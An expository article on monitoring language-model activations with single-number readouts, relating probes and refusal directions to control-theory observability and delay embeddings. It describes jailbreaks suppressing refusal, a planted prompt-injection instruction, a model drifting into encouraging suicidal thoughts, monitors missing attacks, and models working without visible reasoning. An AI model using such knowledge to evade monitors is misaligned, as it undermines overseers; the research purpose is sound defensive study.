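# Which one-dimensional readouts of a model's activations preserve safety-relevant dynamics

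## What is a one-dimensional readout of a model's activations?

A large language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. A one-dimensional readout is a fixed rule that turns one of those lists into a single number. One such rule treats the list as a vector and computes its length. Another runs a small classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and keeps its score. Engineers use these readouts to monitor a model while it runs, recording the number repeatedly and raising an alarm when it crosses a set threshold.

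A model's activations are a list of several thousand numbers that can change in several thousand independent ways. A one-dimensional readout reduces them to a single number, so the rule for computing that number determines which changes a monitor can detect. Four rules recur in research on safety monitoring: the norm, the projection onto a fixed direction, the score of a trained probe, and the margin between word scores.

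### Where the numbers come from

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector for each token, and its layers then update that vector with information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sporting gear, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

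Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic. Write h(i, l) for the vector at token i on entry to layer l. Each layer makes two additions to it:

a = h(i, l) + attention(h(1, l), …, h(i, l))

h(i, l+1) = a + MLP(a)

The attention step uses the vectors at all positions up to i, while the MLP, a small network, uses only the vector at position i. Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, this running vector is called the residual stream. A hidden state is its value at one layer and one token position.

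Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A 500-token response produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. Attention at the next token draws on the vectors at every earlier position, so no single hidden state determines what the model will do next. The full state is everything that, together with future inputs, determines how the model continues, and it is much larger than any one vector a monitor reads.

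### Three clocks

A trajectory is a sequence of hidden states, or of readings taken from them, and it can run on three different clocks.

On the layer clock, the monitor follows a single token's activation vector through the model's layers. In Llama-3-8B, this trajectory has 32 steps and ends before the model produces the next token. Each layer has its own weights, so a direction may not have the same meaning at different layers. Arditi and colleagues therefore compute a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions, then keep the one that works best.

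To follow a readout across tokens, the monitor holds the layer fixed and takes a new reading at each token. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for concepts such as ambition and ran them over 32-sentence stories in which the concept appeared only in two linking sentences. In one such story, at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the reading rose above 0.5 where the text implied ambition and fell back below 0.5 afterwards.

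A readout can be tracked across a conversation by taking one reading per reply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this by averaging the activations over all tokens in each reply, for up to 15 turns, in 100 simulated conversations on each of four kinds of topic. Averaging can hide brief changes, since a ten-token spike gets only 2% of the weight in the mean of a 500-token reply. The readings also depend heavily on the user's messages. The paper found that the latest user message predicted the next reading well, but poorly predicted how far it would move from the previous one. A decline over 15 turns may therefore reflect continued pressure from the user more than any tendency of the model to keep drifting on its own.

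### Four formulas

The norm is the length of the hidden state:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

where d is the number of entries. It registers how large the vector is and nothing about where it points. Lu and colleagues use the average norm only as a scale, to decide how hard to push when they alter a model's activations.

The projection measures how far the hidden state extends along one chosen direction:

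p = r̂ · h = r̂₁h₁ + r̂₂h₂ + … + r̂_d h_d

with r̂ a vector of length 1. For the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues average the activations on harmful instructions, subtract the average on harmless ones, and divide the difference by its own length. They have good reason to care about this direction: in 13 open chat models, erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The formula itself has no special tie to refusal. Lu and colleagues build their "Assistant Axis" in much the same way, from the mean activation of a model in its default helpful character minus the mean over many role-played characters.

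A linear probe also takes a weighted sum, adds a constant, and usually squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses this form to score whole runs of an AI agent as safe or unsafe, after putting every entry of the activations on a common scale. Before the squeezing function σ is applied, a probe and a projection are the same kind of object. The refusal direction gets its weights from the difference between two averages, while the probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples. Because σ always rises with its input, it changes the size of the readings but not their order.

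The logit margin starts from the model's own output layer, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep one list of words typical of compliance and one of words typical of refusal, and at each generated token t compute

S(t) = (mean compliance score) − (mean refusal score)

using the ten highest-scoring words on each list. Above zero, compliance words lead. Below zero, refusal words do. Anyone who can see the model's output scores can compute this margin without touching a hidden state. The logit lens moves the same calculation inside the model, by applying the output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there.

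None of these readings has a natural unit. Park and colleagues warn that a positive margin does not mean the same thing on Qwen as on Llama, and they rescale each margin against reference prompts before comparing models.

### The same hidden state, read four ways

In a hypothetical model whose hidden states have three numbers, the state after a harmful request might be h = (2, 1, 2).

- The norm is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
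- Let the refusal direction be r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0.
- Let a probe for harmful requests have weights w = (1, 0, 1) and constant b = −3. The weighted sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.
- Let the output layer score "Sure" with (1, 1, 0) and "Sorry" with (0, 1, 2). The scores are 3 and 5, so the margin is −2 and the refusal word leads.

Now change the state and compute everything again.

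| Hidden state | Norm | Projection | Probe score | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2), the start | 3 | 2.0 | 0.73 | −2 |
| (2, −1, 2), second number reversed | 3 | 0.4 | 0.73 | −2 |
| (2, 1, −2), third number reversed | 3 | 2.0 | 0.05 | +6 |
| (4, 2, 4), all numbers doubled | 6 | 4.0 | 0.99 | −4 |

Flipping the sign of the second number cuts the projection from 2.0 to 0.4, which a monitor on the refusal direction would record as a sharp drop. The other three readings do not change. Flipping the sign of the third number instead changes the output from "Sorry" to "Sure" and lowers the probe score to almost zero, while the projection stays at 2.0 and the norm stays at 3.

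Doubling the state changes all four values, but the margin in the last row changes partly because the equations above leave out a step. Real models rescale the vector just before the output layer, and with that rescaling the doubled state would give almost the same word scores as the original.

In three dimensions, the projection, the probe's weighted sum and the margin together happen to determine the hidden state completely. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, it can change in 4,093 independent directions without affecting any of three weighted sums. If a monitor keeps only one weighted sum, there are 4,095 such directions. Control theorists use the term observability for whether a series of readings over time can make up for this lost information.

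### What a safety monitor has to follow

The monitor can track a target, a safety-relevant quantity such as whether a refusal is fading, without using all 4,096 of those numbers. Researchers have studied quite different kinds of targets.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Park and colleagues distinguish three ways a jailbreak can succeed. Refusal may appear briefly before the attack suppresses it, start too late to matter, or never start. The finished text can look the same in all three cases.

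A harmful request can also be inside a longer, innocent-looking prompt or in material that the model fetches itself. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) had models review proposed code changes and planted an instruction to accept the change in the contributor's notes. The monitor has to catch cases where the planted instruction changes the model's answer.

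Models can drift from their default character gradually. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, models stayed close to that character while helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when a user worked through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation with a user who was in distress and had not attempted a jailbreak, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

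The onset of a failing response is the token at which the failure begins. For example, a model may open with a polite refusal and start supplying the forbidden content two sentences later. Someone has to mark the onset, by hand or with another model, to judge whether an alarm came in time.

### How to score a monitor

A method detects a bad case if its alarm goes off at any point, but it gives early warning only if the alarm goes off before the onset. Studies easily blur the two because an alarm near the start of a response looks like a warning. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) ran probes on responses from Qwen2.5-32B as the text unfolded, and the best probe typically raised its first alarm about 14% of the way through. They add that this position does not establish that the alarm came before the harmful content. If a response turns harmful in its first sentence,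 an alarm at 14% comes well after the onset.

The false-positive rate is the share of good cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases the monitor catches. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

AUROC does away with the threshold. Draw one bad case and one good case at random; AUROC is the chance that the bad one gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

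AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good cases score 0.6 and 0.2. The bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one bad and one good case, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Most papers lead with AUROC, and it can mislead badly about a working alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on an agent that had just read a planted instruction, and asked whether the agent would go on to carry it out. The AUROC was 0.922. At a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. This is possible because a strict threshold has to sit above nearly all the good cases, and a few high-scoring good cases can push it out of reach of the bad ones even when most pairs are in the right order. (Gao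 had set a minimum of 40 bad cases for the test, so it fell slightly short of its own standard.)

Repeated readings raise the chance of a false alarm, which matters for any readout taken at every token. If each reading of a harmless response has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, for ten readings and 64.2% for twenty. Readings at neighbouring tokens are hardly independent, so the real figure for ten readings could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and it can only be found by counting false alarms over whole responses. Guan and colleagues count this way by taking the highest score in each safe response and setting the threshold from those maxima. This method needs enough safe cases, and Gao calculates that setting a threshold at 5% false alarms with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent ones.

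### Why watch activations, and why with one number?

The usual alternative is to read what the model writes, including its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. For instance, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the models tested before it solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

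Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the whole input, the model and unlimited computing power could learn nothing further from them. The certain advantage of activations is that the model has already computed them. Oldfield and colleagues ran a related test, training some monitors on activations from the original run and others on activations from the same model processing a reworded or reformatted copy of the transcript. The original activations consistently gave better results, by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best substitute.

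One-dimensional readouts take little additional computation when the model is already running. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, a dedicated text monitor needed roughly 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe attached to the running model, though the text monitor ranked responses better, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.971. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that language-model monitors need more than 10,000 times as much computation as its probes. The saving disappears if someone has to run a separate model just to obtain the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends having a probe read everything and pass the cases it flags to a slower monitor that uses more computation.

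A single number also suits the final decision, which is usually whether to intervene. An operator can set one threshold for intervening and move it when false alarms become too frequent. With two hundred numbers, the operator would first need a rule for combining them, and the output of that rule would be a one-dimensional readout. People can also check a single number by eye. Abdelwahab and colleagues plot their ambition probe's readings above the text, so a reader can find the word where the curve rose and judge whether the rise makes sense.

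## When does one number over time determine what we want to know?

A made-up example with two hidden quantities shows what a series of readings can recover. Let r be the strength of a model's refusal and p the pressure on it to comply. At each step both change by fixed rules:

next r = 0.9r − 0.2p

next p = 0.8p

Refusal weakens slightly on its own and faster under pressure, while the pressure fades. A monitor measures only r, and its first reading is 1. The pressure could be any amount at that reading, and how r changes over the next few steps depends heavily on that amount.

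| Pressure at the start | First reading of r | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.14 |

Two readings are enough to find the pressure. Rearranging the rule for r gives

p = (0.9 × first reading − second reading) / 0.2

and with readings of 1 and 0.8 the answer is (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5.

If the monitor reads p instead, it records 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and so on whatever the refusal strength r is, because r does not appear in the rule for p. The readings therefore never reveal r's starting value. Someone who knows the rules could still guess that value and run the rule for r forward with the measured values of p. The error in the guess would shrink by a tenth at every step, leaving less than a tenth of it after 22 steps. Control theorists call this weaker property detectability. It holds here because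 the effect of the starting value fades. If the rule had 1.1r instead of 0.9r, the error would grow.

### Kalman's rank test

The general condition for linear systems comes from Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960, which Aguirre, Portes and Letellier review in *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (2018). Put the n hidden quantities into a vector x. The rules become next x = Ax, with A a table of n × n numbers, and the reading becomes Cx, with C a row of n weights. The successive readings are then Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. Stacking the rows gives the observability matrix:

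O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

A system is observable if readings over a finite time determine its starting state uniquely. Kalman's test says this holds exactly when O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. The stack can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹ because every higher power of A is a weighted sum of the lower ones, so further rows wouldn't raise the rank. Known inputs don't affect the test, because the monitor can calculate their effect on the readings and subtract it.

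For a monitor that reads r, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.9, −0.2). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. For a monitor that reads p, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0.8), so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable.

### Observable in principle, useless in practice

Suppose each reading of r has an independent random error of typical size s. The formula for p multiplies the first error by 4.5 and the second by 5, so the typical error in p is √(4.5² + 5²) × s, or about 6.7s. If pressure affected refusal only a tenth as strongly, with 0.02 in the rule instead of 0.2, the rank would still be 2, but the typical error would be about 67s. With s = 0.05 and a true pressure of 0.5, the typical error is 0.34 under the stronger coupling and 3.4 under the weaker one, which makes the second estimate useless.

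More readings reduce the error, provided the rules hold exactly throughout. The best fit has an error of about 3.7s with three readings and about 1.1s with ten. At the weaker coupling, the error with ten readings is still about 11s.

Observability is therefore a matter of degree as well as of yes or no. In 1975 Bernard Friedland proposed a coefficient for the degree:

δ = smallest eigenvalue of OᵀO / largest eigenvalue of OᵀO

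δ compares the hidden change that affects the readings least with the one that affects them most. A value of 0 means some change does not affect the readings at all, and a value near 1 means all changes affect them about equally. For the monitor that reads r, δ is about 0.012 at the stronger coupling and 0.00012 at the weaker one.

These values depend on the units. If the monitor's designer measures pressure in units ten times as large, the rule with 0.02 becomes the rule with 0.2, and δ rises a hundredfold although the system has not changed. The coupling of 0.02 is a real handicap only if p still varies over the same numerical range. Aguirre, Portes and Letellier warn in *Observability and Synchronization of Neuron Models* (2017) that such coefficients are not normalised and cannot be used to compare different systems. For a monitor, a more useful figure would be the error in its target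 relative to the range over which the target matters.

### When the rules are not linear

In a nonlinear system the same readout can work in one region and fail in another. The test has the same form, but Lie derivatives take the place of CAx, CA²x and the rest. The Lie derivative of a reading is the rate at which the reading changes as the system follows its own rules, written as a function of the current state. Taking the Lie derivative again gives the rate at which that rate changes. If the state x changes at rate f(x) and the reading is h(x), the first of them is

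L_f h(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x)

where ∇h is the list of slopes of h, one for each hidden quantity.

If every small change to the state alters the reading or at least one of its time derivatives to first order, the readings distinguish the true state from nearby states, a property called local observability. For linear rules, this condition reduces to Kalman's test. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a reading of x³ has zero slope at x = 0 but still determines x everywhere, although a little noise near zero causes a large error in x.

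Montanari, Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems*, applied the test to the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of a fluid heated from below:

rate of x₁ = 10(x₂ − x₁)

rate of x₂ = 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃

rate of x₃ = x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃

This system's path has two wings, one mostly at positive x₁ and the other mostly at negative x₁, and it switches between them at irregular intervals. Suppose a monitor reads only x₁. From the equation for x₁, we can recover x₂ as x₁ plus a tenth of x₁'s rate of change. To recover x₃, we need the equation for x₂, where x₃ appears only in the product x₁x₃, so we have to divide by x₁. When x₁ = 0, that product is zero, and x₃ doesn't affect the reading or its first two time derivatives.

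In theory the failure is confined to that plane, but in practice it also affects points nearby. When Montanari and colleagues added a small amount of noise to x₁ and reconstructed all three variables, the error rose sharply whenever the path came near x₁ = 0, which it must cross every time it changes wings.

### One target instead of the full state

The error in x₂ did not rise near the plane because the formula for x₂ never divides by x₁. The same noisy readings recovered x₂ everywhere on the path, so anyone who needed only x₂ could have used this readout, even near the plane.

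The general property is functional observability. Kravaris (2025), in *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers*, has the plainest definition: if two starting states produce the same readings over time, they must have the same value of the target. They may differ in every other respect. For linear systems, Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, write the target as z = Fx. They require that, for any unknown starting state, the inputs and readings over some finite time suffice to determine z at the start. This holds exactly when

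rank [O; F] = rank O

In words, adding the target's row of weights to the observability matrix must not raise its rank. That happens when F is already a weighted sum of the rows of O, and the same weighted sum of the readings then gives the target. In the refusal example,

(0, 1) = 4.5 × (1, 0) − 5 × (0.9, −0.2)

so p is 4.5 times the first reading minus 5 times the second. These are the weights that turned a noise of s into an error of 6.7s. If the target is the whole state, the condition turns back into Kalman's.

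The condition for nonlinear systems has the same form. Montanari, Freitas and colleagues take the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the reading and its Lie derivatives, and append the gradients of the target as extra rows. If this does not raise the matrix's rank anywhere near the current state, the readings determine the target near that state.

We can see the difference between the two properties by adding a third hidden quantity to the refusal example, such as how formal the conversation is. This quantity follows its own rule and influences neither r nor p. Readings of r now give a matrix of rank 2 for a system with three unknowns, so the system is not observable. We can still calculate the pressure as 4.5 times the first reading minus 5 times the second.

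A safety monitor that follows a fading refusal is in this position. Requiring it to recover the full state would rule out nearly every one-dimensional readout by counting alone. In a linear system with 4,096 hidden numbers, a readout that yields one number at a time needs at least 4,096 readings to fix them all, and a 500-token response supplies 500. The pressure took two. (Whether a language model resembles such a system closely enough for these theorems to apply is a separate matter.)

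To tell whether a refusal is fading, we need to know how the target changes as well as its current value. Functional observability covers both, because readings that determine the target for every starting state also determine its later values, as long as nothing unexpected pushes the system in the meantime. This follows from an equivalent form of the rank condition listed by Montanari, Duan and Motter, in which adding F, FA, FA² and so on to the stack does not raise its rank.

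### What the target has to influence

*Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that depends only on which variables influence which. A chain of influence must run from every target to something the monitor reads. A second, more technical condition holds automatically if each target influences its own next value. In the refusal example, pressure influences refusal but not the reverse, so reading r recovers p, but reading p does not recover r. A readout should therefore be downstream of its target.

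The ten-variable example has sensors on two variables, and its observability matrix has rank 9, while recovering the full state would require rank 10. The target is still recoverable, and an estimator for it has to track only two quantities. In a variant where the full state is observable, an estimator for the whole state tracks eight. Removing one of the two sensors in that variant leaves the target recoverable but raises the number of quantities the target's estimator has to track from two to seven. The rank condition guarantees only that an estimator exists, so a monitor's designer would also want to know how many quantities it has to track.

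A diagram of influences also does not distinguish strong links from weak ones. Aguirre and colleagues point out that a system can pass such a test with an extremely weak link. The monitor with a coupling of 0.02 would also pass.

Computing the rank of the observability matrix directly becomes unreliable in large systems, because the matrix contains high powers of A. With 4,096 variables, a factor of 0.9 appears as 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. The Popov-Belevitch-Hautus test, a well-known alternative, avoids these powers by checking the eigenvalues of A one at a time. It agrees with Kalman's test for the full state, but for a single target it can pass when the target cannot be determined from the readings. Montanari, Duan and Motter show this with a chain of three variables. The third variable is constant and sets the rate of change of the second, which sets the rate of change of the first. Readings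 of the third variable never change, so the value of the second cannot be determined from them, yet the test passes. The test is reliable if A has a full set of independent eigenvectors, and also in a somewhat wider class of systems that they identify.

### Pushes that the monitor does not know about

So far we have assumed that all the inputs are known. The monitor has access to the user's next message, but how strongly that message will act on the hidden quantities may be unknown. Suppose an unknown push d acts on the pressure, so that next p = 0.8p + d. Two consecutive readings of r still give the pressure at the first reading, because a push after that reading doesn't affect r until the third. If the push acts on refusal instead, the rule becomes next r = 0.9r − 0.2p + d. If d = 0.2p at every step, the push cancels the effect of the pressure, and the monitor records 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so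 on, as it would with no pressure.

*Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) gives the condition that rules this out for linear systems in continuous time. The condition is that whenever the readings stay at zero, the target must too, whatever the unknown inputs do. Darouach derives a rank test for this condition. With no unknown inputs, it reduces to the functional test, and if the target is also the whole state, it reduces to Kalman's test. In one example, all three hidden variables and the unknown input are nonzero while both readings remain exactly zero. The hidden variables decay toward zero, so any target built from them would at least be detectable.

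This is a much harder condition to meet. An attacker who could change the readout directly, without changing the target, could defeat a monitor that passes every test run without unknown inputs.

### Comparing readouts of the same system

The Rössler system, another three-variable chaotic model, shows how much the choice of reading matters:

rate of x = −y − z

rate of y = x + ay

rate of z = b + z(x − c)

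Here a, b and c are constants. A monitor that reads y can find x from the rate of change of y, and then z from the rate of change of x, without dividing by a quantity that could be zero. A monitor that reads z has the same problem as in the Lorenz system, because x affects the rate of change of z only through the product zx. Finding x therefore requires dividing by z, which is close to zero for most of each cycle.

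The version of Friedland's coefficient for nonlinear systems changes from point to point. Aguirre and colleagues report that its average along the path is 0.133 for y, 0.022 for x and 0.006 for z.

The average makes z look like a better readout than it usually is. Shaa and Guet (2026), in *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series*, computed medians along the path instead and got 0.141 for y, 0.013 for x and less than 0.00000001 for z. The average for z is probably raised by short spikes during which z is a decent readout, even though it is useless at a typical moment. The median matters more for a monitor that takes readings all the time.

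A good choice therefore exists for the Rössler system. Shaa and Guet looked for one in the Lorenz system by screening 12 candidate readings, including the three variables themselves, sums such as x₁ + x₂, and products such as x₁x₂x₃. They computed the coefficient for each at 50,000 points along a path. To count as a clear improvement over x₁, a reading needed a median coefficient at least ten times higher. Its coefficient also had to be fairly even along the path, with the 95th percentile less than ten times the 1st.

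None of the 12 formulas met both criteria. x₃ had the best median, 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, about five times the 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ for x₁. The 95th percentile for x₃ was roughly 660 times its 1st. Formulas that combined variables mostly did worse, and the product of all three did worst. Twelve formulas are a small sample of the possible ones, so a better one may exist, but it is not among the obvious candidates.

The same study also illustrates the warning about comparing systems. Shaa and Guet fitted equations to noisy readings of x₁ from Lorenz and x from Rössler, then used the equations to forecast. The median coefficient for the Rössler reading is nearly 1,800 times that for the Lorenz reading. With noise at 15% of the signal's spread, the best Rössler forecast lasted 10 time units and the best Lorenz forecast lasted 4.2. But small errors grow much faster in the Lorenz system. In multiples of the time a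 small error takes to grow by a factor of e, the Lorenz forecast lasted longer, at 3.8 against 0.7 for Rössler.

A readout can also be good for one target and bad for another in the same system. Montanari, Freitas and colleagues studied the Cord system, which has a fast and a slow oscillation, using readings from a variable that mostly follows the fast one. The fast phase was easy to recover almost everywhere, but estimates of the slow phase were extremely sensitive to noise over a large part of the path. A monitor meant to catch slow drift over a conversation could have the same problem if its readout mostly reflects the latest sentence.

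A system with more variables is harder to observe through just one of them. Gonzalez, Lainscsek and Sejnowski (2020), in *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis*, include a nine-variable version of the Lorenz system. They score each variable from 0 to 1 based on how complicated the equations linking it to the others are, and treat 0.75 as the threshold for good observability. No variable scored above 0.04, and earlier work had found that observing the full state well requires measuring at least five of the nine. Yet one variable with a score of 0 had been enough to build a working model of the dynamics at one setting. A system may visit only a small part of its state space, and one variable can distinguish the states it visits without determining every other variable in general.

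### When a readout merges distinct states

The reading x₃ came first in the Lorenz screening, but it cannot show which wing the system is on, even without noise and with an unlimited history. The coefficient does not detect this defect. The Lorenz equations still hold if we reverse the signs of x₁ and x₂ and leave x₃ alone, because every term in the rules for x₁ and x₂ changes sign, while the product x₁x₂ in the rule for x₃ stays the same. Each path therefore has a mirror image on the opposite wing with exactly the same x₃ at every moment.

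The coefficient misses this because it measures only whether the readings distinguish a state from its close neighbours, and the mirror image of a state is usually far away. Gonzalez and colleagues note more generally that observability is a local property and symmetry a global one, and that at least two variables are needed to reconstruct the Lorenz symmetry. Their own method fits a short equation to each recorded series and ranks the variables by the size of the error, and it put x₃ last of the three.

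Some targets can be recovered from x₃ even though it merges each state with its mirror image. The product x₁x₂ is the same for both states, and by the rule for x₃ it equals the rate of change of x₃ plus 8/3 of x₃. The sign of x₁ differs between the two states, so no calculation on x₃ can recover it. A monitor's readout can determine a target only if all the states it merges have the same value of that target.

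A readout with a symmetry permanently merges states only if the system's rules share that symmetry. Suppose the monitor in the refusal example reads the length √(r² + p²), where negative r means that the model leans towards compliance. The states (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) both have length 1.12. Under the original rules they remain mirror images, so the monitor records the same lengths for a refusing model and a complying one at every later step. Adding a constant push of 0.1 to the rule for r breaks the symmetry. The next readings are then 0.98 and 0.81, which distinguish the two states.

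## Can a history of readings replace the missing dimensions?

Suppose a point moves around a unit circle by 30° at each step, and a monitor records only its horizontal position. A reading of 0.5 fits two positions, 60° and 300°. One step later, the first point is at 90° and reads 0, while the second is at 330° and reads 0.87, so two successive readings can tell them apart.

Several successive readings stacked into one vector form a delay vector. Write x for the state, f for the rule that produces the next state, and h for the readout. The delay vector with d readings is

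Φ(x) = (h(x), h(f(x)), h(f²(x)), …, h(fᵈ⁻¹(x)))

where f² means applying the rule twice. The rank tests for observability use the system's rules as well as its readings. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that, for typical smooth systems and readouts, long enough delay vectors correspond one-to-one with the states. Someone who doesn't know the rules can therefore work with the delay vectors instead.

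### Takens' theorem

Stark (1999) states the result precisely in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*. The states form a compact manifold of dimension m, which means a smooth, bounded shape without edges, such as a circle (m = 1) or the surface of a ball (m = 2). If d is at least 2m + 1, then for typical pairs of f and h, Φ is an embedding, which means that different states have different delay vectors and every small change to the state changes the delay vector to first order.

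The system must be deterministic, so that the present state fixes the next one, and autonomous, so that the rule never changes and nothing outside the system affects it. The rule must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so it can't send two states to the same successor. If it did, all later readings from those two states would be identical. The readout must be a smooth function of the state alone, and the monitor must record it at equal intervals without error.

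The number 2m + 1 comes from the number of dimensions needed to avoid self-crossings. A closed curve in a plane may cross itself like a figure eight, and nudging the curve slightly only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a slight nudge separates the strands. Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, sketches the general argument by cutting the set of states into pieces of width ε. There are about ε⁻ᵐ pieces, which form about ε⁻²ᵐ pairs. In d dimensions, a given pair overlaps with probability about εᵈ, so the expected number of overlaps is about εᵈ⁻²ᵐ, which shrinks to zero with ε if d is greater than 2m.

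A closed curve cut into 100 pieces has about 10,000 pairs of pieces. In a plane, each pair overlaps with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so we expect roughly one crossing. In three dimensions, the probability is 1 in a million, and the expected number of crossings falls to 0.01. The point on the circle needed only two readings because its delay vectors happen to trace an ellipse, which doesn't cross itself.

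This argument assumes the d numbers are independent measurements. Hassler Whitney proved in 1936 that 2m + 1 different readouts taken at the same moment are typically enough. Takens later showed that one readout taken at 2m + 1 successive moments is typically enough too.

A delay vector that determines the state also determines everything that depends on the state, including the next reading and any safety-relevant target. But the theorem recovers the states only up to an unknown smooth change of coordinates, so it doesn't give a formula for computing these from the delay vector. A monitor's designer would still need labelled examples to learn which delay vectors correspond to a fading refusal.

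### Systems in which every readout fails

The word "typical" applies to the system as well as the readout. Take two hidden quantities that both shrink by a tenth at every step:

next u = 0.9u

next v = 0.9v

A monitor that reads u + v records 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on from both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reading 2u + v instead would distinguish those two states, but not (1, 0) from (0, 2). Stark proves that nonlinear readouts have the same problem. If a system has a resting point with two independent directions that grow or shrink at the same rate, then for any smooth readout, some small change to the state has no first-order effect on any reading.

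A history of readings can also fail because of the sampling interval. If a system goes round a loop once every ten seconds and the monitor takes a reading every ten seconds, all its readings are equal. The history then gives no more information about the system's position than one reading, and a single number cannot distinguish all the points on the loop.

Sauer explains why sampling every five seconds also fails. The readings alternate between two values, a and b. Moving the starting point halfway round the loop swaps a and b, so a − b changes sign and must be zero at some starting point in between. That point and the one opposite it give the same constant readings forever. Changing the readout only moves this pair of positions, but a different sampling interval can remove it.

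### Counting the dimensions the system uses

Many systems settle onto a small part of their state space, called an attractor. An attractor is often a fractal rather than a smooth surface, so its dimension needs a broader definition. If the number of boxes of width ε needed to cover it grows like ε⁻ᴰ as ε shrinks, D is its box-counting dimension. For example, removing the middle third of a line segment, then of each remaining piece, and so on, leaves 2ⁱ pieces of width 3⁻ⁱ after i rounds. The set left in the limit has dimension log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

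Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli extended the theorem to such sets in 1991. The number of readings has to exceed 2D, where D is the dimension of the attractor alone. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension slightly above 2, so Sauer gives five readings as sufficient, while the 2m + 1 formula gives seven for its three variables. A system with 4,096 hidden numbers that settled onto an attractor of the same dimension would also need five readings, instead of the 8,193 that the formula gives.

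Their theorem also requires that, for each p up to the number of readings, the states that repeat every p steps form a set of dimension less than p/2. At a resting point, p = 1 and all readings in the delay vector are equal, so the monitor effectively has one number. One number can typically separate all the points of a set only if the set's dimension is below one half. The condition therefore allows isolated resting points, which have dimension zero, but excludes a line of them, which has dimension one.

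*A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) roughly halves the number of readings needed by allowing the delay map to merge states that the system visits with probability zero. A monitor could tolerate these exceptions, but if the readings were noisy, it could still confuse nearby states that the map almost merges.

D is usually unknown, so a common procedure is to build delay vectors of increasing length, estimate the dimension of the set they form, and stop when the estimate levels off.

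### What "generic" promises

Takens' theorem holds for generic pairs of systems and readouts, meaning an open and dense set of them. An arbitrarily small adjustment can turn any failing pair into a working one (density), and a working pair still works after any sufficiently small adjustment (openness).

An open and dense set can still have low probability. For example, we could surround every fraction between 0 and 1 with a tiny interval, choosing the intervals so that their lengths add up to at most 0.01. Together they form an open and dense set, but a random number between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of falling in it. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli showed that, for a fixed system that meets the conditions on repeating states, a readout drawn at random from a suitable family works with probability one.

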